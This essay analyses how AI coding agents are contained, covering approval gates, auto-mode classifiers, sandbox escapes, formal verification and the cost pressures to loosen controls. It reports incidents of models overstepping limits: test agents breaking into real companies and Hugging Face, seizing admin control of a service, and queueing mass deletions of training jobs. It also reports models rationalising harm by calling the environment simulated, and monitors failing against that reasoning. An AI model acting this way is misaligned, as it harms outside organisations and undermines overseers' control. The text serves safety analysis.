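Auto mode performs worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of risky actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that switching is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

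### Whether this is the bitter lesson

A learned system is taking over a job from a safeguard outside the model, which seems to support Sutton's argument. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models are better at recognising both risks and what the user intended. If this continues, the learned reviewer will improve with each generation of models, unlike the tired human it replaces.

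But the classifier has replaced only the human's judgement. Ordinary software still holds the command until an answer arrives and counts the refusals. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox also handled almost 93% of the actions without review, so auto-review had to make 720 decisions instead of 10,000 and had fewer chances to get one wrong.

The human approver was also the least typical part of containment, because an approver has to work out what a command means and whether it fits the task. A file rule doesn't depend on understanding what an agent is trying to do. Models are learning to make the approver's judgments, much as they learned to reason without step-by-step prompts. The bitter lesson therefore applies to routine approvals, but that doesn't mean it also applies to the file rule.

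Unlike a human reviewer, a trained classifier doesn't get tired, and auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. But an attacker who finds a request that fools the classifier may be able to use it against everyone running the same version. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead auto-review, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees.

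A classifier can only estimate whether a user has consented. If the user hasn't decided whether an agent may overwrite the project's history, the most a better model can do is detect that the conversation doesn't contain the answer and prompt the user for it.

### More actions, harder questions

Without a model as reviewer, people would have to review the 720 approvals in OpenAI's example themselves. At 16.3 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the simplest prompt, this would take more than three hours. With the design that led to the fewest unsafe approvals, it would take more than six and a half hours. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A faster agent requests approvals sooner but doesn't reduce the time people need to read each request.

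Approval prompts are also getting harder to answer as agents write more complicated commands, though short commands can be just as difficult. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 105 incidents involving user review, 31 included a prompt that didn't give the user enough information to judge the effect on their files.

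A capable model may also be good at persuading people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy questions in text conversations. Debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more.

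The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

These experiments covered political opinions and charitable donations, so they don't show how easily an agent could persuade someone to approve a command. But Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it. Their result also suggests a remedy that doesn't require a more sceptical approver. The harness can limit how much the agent writes in an approval request, or omit its arguments and show only recorded facts about the action.

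Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from what its automated reviewer, a classifier, reads, so that Claude can't argue for an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because they may contain planted instructions. OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to more text that could mislead it.

### Keeping people for irreversible decisions

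People can still be useful at the gate if they are asked fewer, more important questions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. An agent can edit a backed-up file without approval, but a large payment, a public announcement or the deletion of the only copy of a database should wait for a person.

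Engineers can shorten the list of actions that need human approval by making more of them reversible. If deleted files go to an archive that the agent can't empty for 30 days, the owner doesn't need to approve each deletion. A message to a customer can't be made reversible in this way because the customer may read it immediately.

An approver who gets three questions instead of 720 could spend ten minutes on each, which is enough time to open the file and check where its contents came from. Although auto mode had better test results, Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

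Asking people less often doesn't guarantee that they answer more carefully, though. Yan let one group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for a group that reviewed every action. But they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for the group that reviewed everything. For a third group, a model reviewed the actions and escalated all seven unrequested ones, but people still approved 46.1% of them.

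Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. A traveller may be happy to buy a $25 lounge pass she hadn't thought to request, and she is entitled to spend her own money. The study counted this as overreach because it went beyond the task, but the gate worked in such cases because the user got to decide. It worked less well if people approved the deletion of a work file without considering whether they might need it.

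Owners can check whether their approvers are paying attention by using the method from Anthropic's experiment. The harness could occasionally show approvers a dangerous request that it will never carry out, and record their answer. This would measure how often approvers catch dangerous requests and make such requests less rare.

Developers should write the list of actions that need human approval by hand where possible. If a model decides which actions need approval, a dangerous action that it misjudges will never reach the approver. A developer can easily require approval for every call to a payment tool, but no short list covers everything a shell command might do. The gate for shell commands therefore has to rely partly on a classifier, with the sandbox limiting the damage when the classifier is wrong.

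For the most damaging actions, the approver should also be someone other than the person who instructed the agent. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a colleague who hadn't seen the attacker's email would have had more reason than the deceived employee to ask where the credentials were going.

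## Whether the boundaries hold against stronger models

An approval gate works only while the agent is inside its boundary, because an agent that has escaped its sandbox can act without asking anyone. A boundary can fail because people set it up wrongly and leave open a connection they believe is closed. Even when it is set up correctly, it can fail because the software that enforces it has an undiscovered flaw. Checking the settings can catch a setup error but not a software flaw. OpenAI disclosed a failure caused by a software flaw on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed one caused by a setup error on 30 July.

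### Environments left online by mistake

AI developers test their models' hacking ability on practice targets in a closed network. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some environments run by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had a live internet connection, although the prompt told Claude there wasn't one. Neither company had noticed that they had misunderstood each other.

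Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. It used only basic methods and did not have to break out of any containment. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't show how often the connection was open, because a model that could solve its exercise inside the network had little reason to look outside. The count also depended on how Anthropic searched. Its first review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

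A stronger model makes this kind of mistake more dangerous even if the model never attacks the boundary. Each of the seven runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that lost track of its task after an hour would probably never have reached a real company, and the open connection would have done no harm.

Better behaviour by Anthropic's models could also have prevented the damage, but Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic at first thought the models had mostly made an honest mistake about being in a simulation, but later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly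 stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company. That rate is still far too high to rely on the models' restraint alone. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

OpenAI had closed the direct connection, but its agents got out of their test environment through previously unknown flaws in supporting software and broke into Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

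An ordinary security review might miss such a route for two reasons, both drawn from OpenAI's lessons. First, agents can share discoveries and combine several weaknesses, so a reviewer who assesses each weakness separately may consider all of them minor. Second, the environment keeps changing, and several unrelated changes over a few weeks can open a gap that none of them would have opened alone, so a boundary that passed inspection may no longer hold weeks later.

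Wrong settings are probably a more common problem than models breaking the sandbox. Anthropic searched recent internal tests of its unreleased models and found several wrong settings that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking the sandbox itself to reach something forbidden (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). But Anthropic had written in May that Claude models had at times escaped a sandbox to complete a task, so real escapes aren't unique to OpenAI's models.

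### Repairing the boundaries

Anthropic admitted that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had been strengthening its own systems since April, including by setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. That work hadn't covered tests run by outside partners, where the incidents happened.

Partners must now agree to a set of practices before they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, the test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the partner must verify this before every evaluation. In the prompt, partners should instruct the model not to access the internet rather than tell it that it can't. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that can't finish a task often look for another way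 to do it.

OpenAI is restricting outgoing traffic across its research clusters to a small set of approved destinations. Its riskiest workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached pages. They must also run in virtual machines, with network controls at both the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is adding controls to keep a compromised program from changing its own network boundary, in line with Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

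Both companies also use their models to attack their own sandboxes. Anthropic's partners should have the model they are testing look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. This can expose both wrong settings and unknown flaws. Unlike a fixed checklist, the test also gets harder as models improve, because the attacker is as skilled as the agent the sandbox has to contain.

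Anderson's objection to such tests still applies, because a failed attempt doesn't prove that no way out exists. If a model would find a way out in one run out of 1,000, a trial of 100 runs would miss it about 90% of the time, but 10,000 runs would almost certainly include an escape. Anthropic therefore recommends testing at length beforehand. A misaligned model might also find a hole and not report it, so the supervisors need to monitor what it does as well as read its conclusions.

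### Old components and new ones

Anthropic found that standard components held while the software it wrote itself failed. OpenAI's experience complicates that finding, because the software that failed there came from another company.

The two cases are consistent if a component's reliability as a boundary depends on the job it was tested for. Hypervisors are designed to confine hostile code, and skilled attackers have spent years trying to get through them. A service that supplies software packages is meant to help a company's developers, so its makers had less reason to expect that thousands of capable users would search it for a way out. Such a service isn't a good boundary just because it was bought. Engineers choosing a component should therefore ask who has attacked it before, and whether it was attacked in the role it will now have.

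Even a long record of withstanding attack is now weaker evidence that a boundary will hold. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (December 2026) reported that Claude had found new flaws in macOS and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. It also found flaws in Caliptra, which verifies a computer's firmware, and in the compiler for Rust, the language of AWS's Strands Box. These flaws don't necessarily provide a way out of a sandbox, but people had missed the ones in macOS and Linux despite studying both systems closely for decades.

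The tests concerned logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. These bugs are especially relevant to containment because an access check that wrongly allows a request doesn't crash the program, so automated tools that look for crashes won't catch it.

Anthropic also measured how quickly models are improving at this, using 21 old bugs from four widely used open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the increase could come from memory, because the newest models recalled most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, the three models found zero, one and five, respectively. The sample is small, but it suggests that this year's models can find some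 flaws that last year's missed.

### When layers multiply

Using several components can protect against an undiscovered flaw in any one of them. If a sandbox and a network filter each fail against 1% of attacks, and their failures are independent, then only 1 in 10,000 attacks gets past both (1% × 1%).

Now suppose that both run on the same kernel, and that a tenth of each one's failures come from kernel flaws that disable both together. If *s* is the chance of a shared failure and *q* is the chance that a layer otherwise fails for reasons of its own, the chance that all *n* layers fail is

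*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*^*n*.

Here *s* is 0.1% and *q* is about 0.9%.

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

If the layers share a weakness, the third layer barely reduces the risk, and even 20 layers couldn't bring it below 0.1%. Adding a firewall on a separate machine that also failed 1% of the time, but never for the same reasons, would cut the two-layer risk from 0.108% to about 0.001%.

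Layers can share a weakness without sharing any code. In Anthropic's tests, the network setup and the prompt were both based on the mistaken belief that the environment was offline. The prompt gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional, so the same mistake weakened both the boundary and the model's restraint. OpenAI's two layers of network control could have a similar problem if the same engineer wrote the rules for both from one incorrect list.

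A monitor can share the weakness of the model it monitors. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and auto mode would have blocked two. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A firewall can't fail this way because it doesn't evaluate the model's reasoning.

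The agent's skill is itself a shared cause of failure. Suppose one model in ten is strong enough to beat each layer 10% of the time, and the others never succeed. Each layer's average failure rate is still 1%, but a strong model beats both layers 1% of the time, so the average rate for both is 0.1%, not the 0.01% that multiplying the two averages would give. If every new model is as strong as that one, the rate for both rises to 1%. Failure rates measured on older models therefore go out of date for all the layers at once.

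OpenAI argues that when controls are independent, agents have to get past all of them at once. That's true only if someone notices the first breach. Otherwise, an agent that gets past one layer unnoticed can spend as long as it likes on the next, so the value of a second layer depends partly on how quickly people respond when the first one fails. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this calculation in hindsight.

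Reducing the number of attempts also helps. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and harness that Codex customers get, instead of the lighter prompts it uses in research. With this setup, attempts to compromise infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of their earlier rate. If the boundary stopped the same share of attempts as before, escapes would fall by the same factor.

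Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks developers also have to work on agents' motivations. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motivations don't change. OpenAI's result supports her view. But developers often remove the usual prompts and classifiers to measure what a model can do, and a prompt may do little once an attacker is directing the agent. In those situations, the boundary has to stop attempts that training and instructions haven't prevented.

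### The same skill on both sides

The models that find holes in boundaries can also help people close them. Finding a flaw helps whoever does it first, attacker or defender. Exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack) mainly helps attackers, though it also helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit development. Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work, so the organisations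 may have found more flaws because they searched more.

The code library curl provided a harder test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. This is encouraging for containment because it suggests that repeated searches can use up the flaws that current models can find, at least in carefully maintained code. The software that enforces a sandbox could reach the same state if it were small and rarely changed, although a later model might still find new flaws.

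Most software is a long way from that point. Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Checking the findings also takes time. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found in 281 projects, and about 91% of the reviewed ones were real. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Until someone fixes a flaw and users install the fix, another strong model may rediscover it.

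Companies can move faster on systems they control. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A developer containing its own model has a further advantage over a company defending itself against outside attackers, because it can have the new model search the boundary for flaws and fix the ones found before giving the model any other work.

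So far, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders where patches are slow, which includes much of the open-source code that sandboxes depend on. It seems to help defenders more where they can look for flaws before attackers do and fix them themselves. Even there, an agent can escape if the defender leaves one usable route open.

### What a proof covers

Formal verification can prove that certain flaws don't exist. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that it could replace the rush to patch flaws one by one, though Galois is a formal-methods company and so has an interest in the idea.

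An engineer begins with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. For a sandbox that restricts writing, part of it might be:

For every program *p* and file *f*, if *p* changes *f*, then the pair (*p*, *f*) is on the list of permitted writes.

Engineers then prove that the code satisfies this statement in every possible execution, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The proof covers every combination of programs and files, far more than a tester could try, including any that a model much cleverer than the engineers might choose. This is the complete analysis that Anderson wanted for a reference monitor.

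seL4 showed in 2009 that people could do this for a real kernel. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as the first general-purpose kernel with such a proof. It is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it had 8,700 lines of C code and needed 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for every line of code. The work took 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of C would take about 2,300 person-years, and Linux has tens of millions of lines.

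The original proof showed that seL4's C code met its specification. It assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code were correct, and it didn't cover the programs running on the kernel. A proof also can't rule out harm outside its specification, such as the disk-quota signal in the kernel that Millen had proved secure.

### Proofs written by models

AI has now reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

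Claude turned those tests into specifications. Where a test had tried many inputs and looked for a crash, the specification required that no input covered by the proof could cause one. Claude then wrote proofs about the compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they didn't rely on the compiler being correct. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Some proofs failed because the code was wrong, so Claude fixed it and proved that the new version met the specification. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which explains how years of testing could have missed it.

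Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. This is an unusual combination of Sutton's methods, learning and search, with the hand-written limits they might seem to threaten. Those methods find the proof, and can find harder ones with more computation, but the resulting protection isn't learned. The approach also partly meets the demand in *The Sweet Lesson* that safety methods should improve with computation.

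The 123 libraries are not yet a proven sandbox. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. They apply to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors and a simplified model of Linux. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and a kernel has to handle many programs at once. The proofs also establish only the properties that Claude stated, so a library that never crashes can still send a file to the wrong person.

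Writing the specification may therefore become the hardest part. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything. For example, Anthropic could have correctly proved that Claude Cowork's original proxy forwarded traffic only to approved domains, and the attacker would still have received the files.

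A proven kernel wouldn't have kept Irregular's test environments offline either, because the setting it enforced would still have been wrong. But settings can also have precise specifications, such as "no route leads from this machine to the internet." Ordinary software can check that statement against a map of the network each time someone changes a rule. The map has to include everything that each shared service can reach, and the check has to assume that an agent may take over any of those services.

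## The cost of containment and the pressure to loosen it

Even a proven sandbox protects people only while they run their agents inside it. Containment controls also block or slow some useful work, and that work becomes more valuable as models improve, so an owner may abandon a control that works as well as ever.

### Why better models get more access

For the imaginary company with 100,000 agent tasks a year, containment saved $950,000 with the better model. If containment also prevents 5% of the tasks, and each would have been worth $50, the lost work costs $250,000 a year and the company should keep containment. If the next model could do tasks worth $300 each, the lost work would cost $1.5 million, and the company would make more money without containment even if it still saved $950,000.

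Wider access also increases the damage from a failure, which could outweigh the benefit of loosening the limits. But a company mostly considers its own losses, and the agents that got out of test environments in 2026 broke into other organisations' systems. A company that ignores such harm will loosen its limits sooner than the people exposed to the harm would want.

Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its post on containment. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the benefits lost by not deploying them grow until adoption is the better choice, provided the company can make the products safe. By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude access that it would have refused a year earlier. It says its developers are more productive as a result, but does not say by how much.

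Anthropic reports an internal incident that suggests how far such access can reach. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running containers, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, which uses a trained classifier, flagged the commands before they ran. If Claude's credentials would have allowed the deletions, only that classifier protected the jobs.

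### What containment costs

The products described earlier illustrate the everyday costs:

| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Lost functions | Code in claude.ai's container can't use the files on the user's computer |
| Slower work | A virtual machine has to start before the agent can run code in it |
| Engineering time | Codex's Windows sandbox needed extra user accounts and separate programs for setup and launching commands |
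| Support | Cowork stopped working if its virtual machine failed to start, and customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor it |

A product's maker can spread the engineering cost over all its customers. But a missing function inconveniences each user every time they need it, which gives them a reason to look for a way around the sandbox.

AI developers face the same trade-off in their own research. OpenAI writes that the controls in its research environment "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat. Some work needed web pages or software packages, so OpenAI supplied them through internal services. Its agents later used the package service to get out of the environment.

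Stricter isolation could slow research considerably. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It also postponed the first phase of its isolation project from May to September because it expected more benefit from improving security across the company. By October it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. It gave no figure for the loss. It planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

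### What Anthropic spent in 2026

Anthropic's security team concluded in early April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

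If the 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, it took 25 to 38 person-years, more than the 20 spent verifying seL4. Only part of that time went into containing agents, because the work also protected customer data and made the models harder for people to steal.

The July incidents led to further delays. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, writes that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks.

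In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would use the time for security and alignment and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

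Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and was replacing other companies' software with its own, which Claude was helping to write. Replacing that software removes some outside weaknesses but carries a risk, since the parts of Anthropic's containment that failed in its products were ones it had built itself.

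Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei acknowledging "costly delays" and notes that the company, which had listed its shares on 19 November, now has to manage Wall Street's expectations. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't seem to object to it. But shares can move for many reasons, and one day's rise doesn't show how investors would react to a year of delays.

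Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also reward caution, because recruits and customers choose a company for its responsible practices and competitors then copy those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial pressure towards lower standards is very real. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that its effort to lead draws other companies into racing faster.

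### The alert in June

When a monitor detects a problem, someone has to decide whether to stop the work. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a security tool detected suspicious activity in the company's research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped.

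The activity continued until the package service failed on 4 July. Responders then found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the public internet through a different flaw.

In its report, OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff gave that advice or attribute the decision to commercial pressure. It says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

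Alderson points out that the monitoring worked and "then the run carried on". He suspects false alarms are part of the wider problem, since people stop believing a system that is usually wrong. At Anthropic, for example, reviewers sometimes dismissed real warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

Pausing for every alert can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If nine out of ten are false and each pause costs $20,000, pausing every time costs $200,000 for each real problem caught. That is worth paying if the problem would have cost more. But the staff experience nine pointless interruptions for each useful one, and they may never learn what the useful one prevented.

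OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds. That would remove the temptation to wait and see, though a person who responds could still wrongly dismiss the alert.

OpenAI has shown that it will stop work when it considers the risk too high. In September it again halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not meet its safety requirements.

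### What users switch off

Users also loosen controls, usually without a security team to object. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt.

Many of these rules allow almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It doesn't specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so between 24% and 48% of active users had approved practically every command in advance.

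UpGuard, a security company, found lower rates in about 18,000 settings files. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python program and 2.6% gave the agent direct access to a shell. UpGuard counted files while Anthropic counted active users, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

None of these figures measures how many agents run without containment. A developer who turns off approval prompts inside a virtual machine may be safer than one who approves every command on a laptop that stores passwords. Anthropic's post on containment reports how much the sandbox reduces these prompts but omits the most useful number, how many users turn it on.

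Experience can encourage people to loosen controls even when the danger is real. If one unprotected session in 10,000 ends in disaster, a developer who runs 500 sessions has about a 95% chance of never having a disaster, and she may reasonably feel that nothing goes wrong. But across a million such sessions, about 100 would end in disaster.

Many users never change their settings, so the default matters. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or employer had chosen another mode. This partly reverses the loosening, because auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow any program, and the commands they would have allowed still go to the classifier. Codex's usual mode for local work relies on its sandbox instead, with a review only when the agent needs an exception.

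The better a model is trained, the less protection users appear to lose by switching off the checks around it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded under Codex's auto-review and 19.03% succeeded when Codex had full access. With Anthropic's latest models, none succeeded in auto mode and an average of 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed.

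The test gives Claude users only limited grounds for dropping the checks. It covered planted instructions, but not an agent's own mistakes or a user deceived by an attacker, and the attackers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model. Willison, who had predicted a major coding-agent security disaster in 2026, wants more independent confirmation and suggests that a malicious software package might still succeed.

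### When containment pays for itself

A sandbox can save its users time, because an agent that can't do much damage doesn't need constant supervision. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent 16.3 seconds reading each of the shortest descriptions. At that rate, a developer who gets 100 permission prompts a day would spend 27 minutes reading them. Sandboxing removed 84% of prompts at Anthropic, and the same reduction would save this developer almost 23 minutes a day. A sandbox that took four hours to set up would save that much time in about 11 working days.

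Fisher, a software engineer, takes this argument further in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*. He compares Bob, who approves each of Claude's actions, with Alice, who has switched approvals off. Fisher worries more about Bob, because Bob keeps credentials on his machine that he doesn't trust Claude with and will eventually approve the wrong action. Alice has to give her agent only credentials it can use safely, because nothing else will stop it.

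The argument works if Alice restricts the credentials. Turning off approvals doesn't force her to, and someone who turns them off out of impatience may leave every password where the agent can reach it. That user has also already saved the 23 minutes, so a sandbox would add work without further reducing prompts.

Auto mode also competes with the sandbox, because it lets agents work unattended without the user setting up an isolated environment. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, uses it to run research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, but a gain of that size would help explain why companies want fewer interruptions.

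Containment therefore doesn't always save enough time to justify its cost. The financial case is strongest when a company wouldn't otherwise let the agent run unattended, for example because a single mistake could destroy its customer database. For low-stakes work, a free classifier may be nearly as convenient, even if it gives less protection.

### Who can require containment

The Australian Signals Directorate, its partner agencies and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend containment in their guidance on privileges and sandboxes, but companies don't have to follow it.

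Industry guidance is more detailed. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) recommends that the operating system enforce an agent's isolation, that credentials expire quickly, and that operators verify before each run that the sandbox blocks what it should. CoSAI cannot enforce these recommendations, and it notes that the leading developers have so far only planned several of the controls. For example, an allowlist for outgoing internet traffic was among the goals in Anthropic's roadmap.

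The roadmap doesn't bind Anthropic, which says the goals in it may change. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company calls them "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Amodei's recent measures are also provisional. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents them as experiments.

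Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made a joint promise at the White House on 29 September (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the controls, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. They should also ensure that their models don't hack systems in unintended ways. A sandbox would help with that, but the magazine's summary doesn't mention requiring one.

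President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a self-regulatory framework. An outside auditor may make it harder for a company to drop a control quietly, but the accord gives regulators no new power to make the company restore it.

Customers can make stricter demands because a vendor that wants their business has to meet them, and a contract can make them enforceable. But these demands don't always favour stronger isolation. The security teams that evaluated Cowork wanted to monitor the agent, and running it in a virtual machine made that harder.

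An employer can also have an administrator use Claude Code's managed settings to fix the permission mode for its staff or turn auto mode off, and the software enforces that choice whatever individual developers prefer. The employer can use the same power to move away from hand-written rules. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands.

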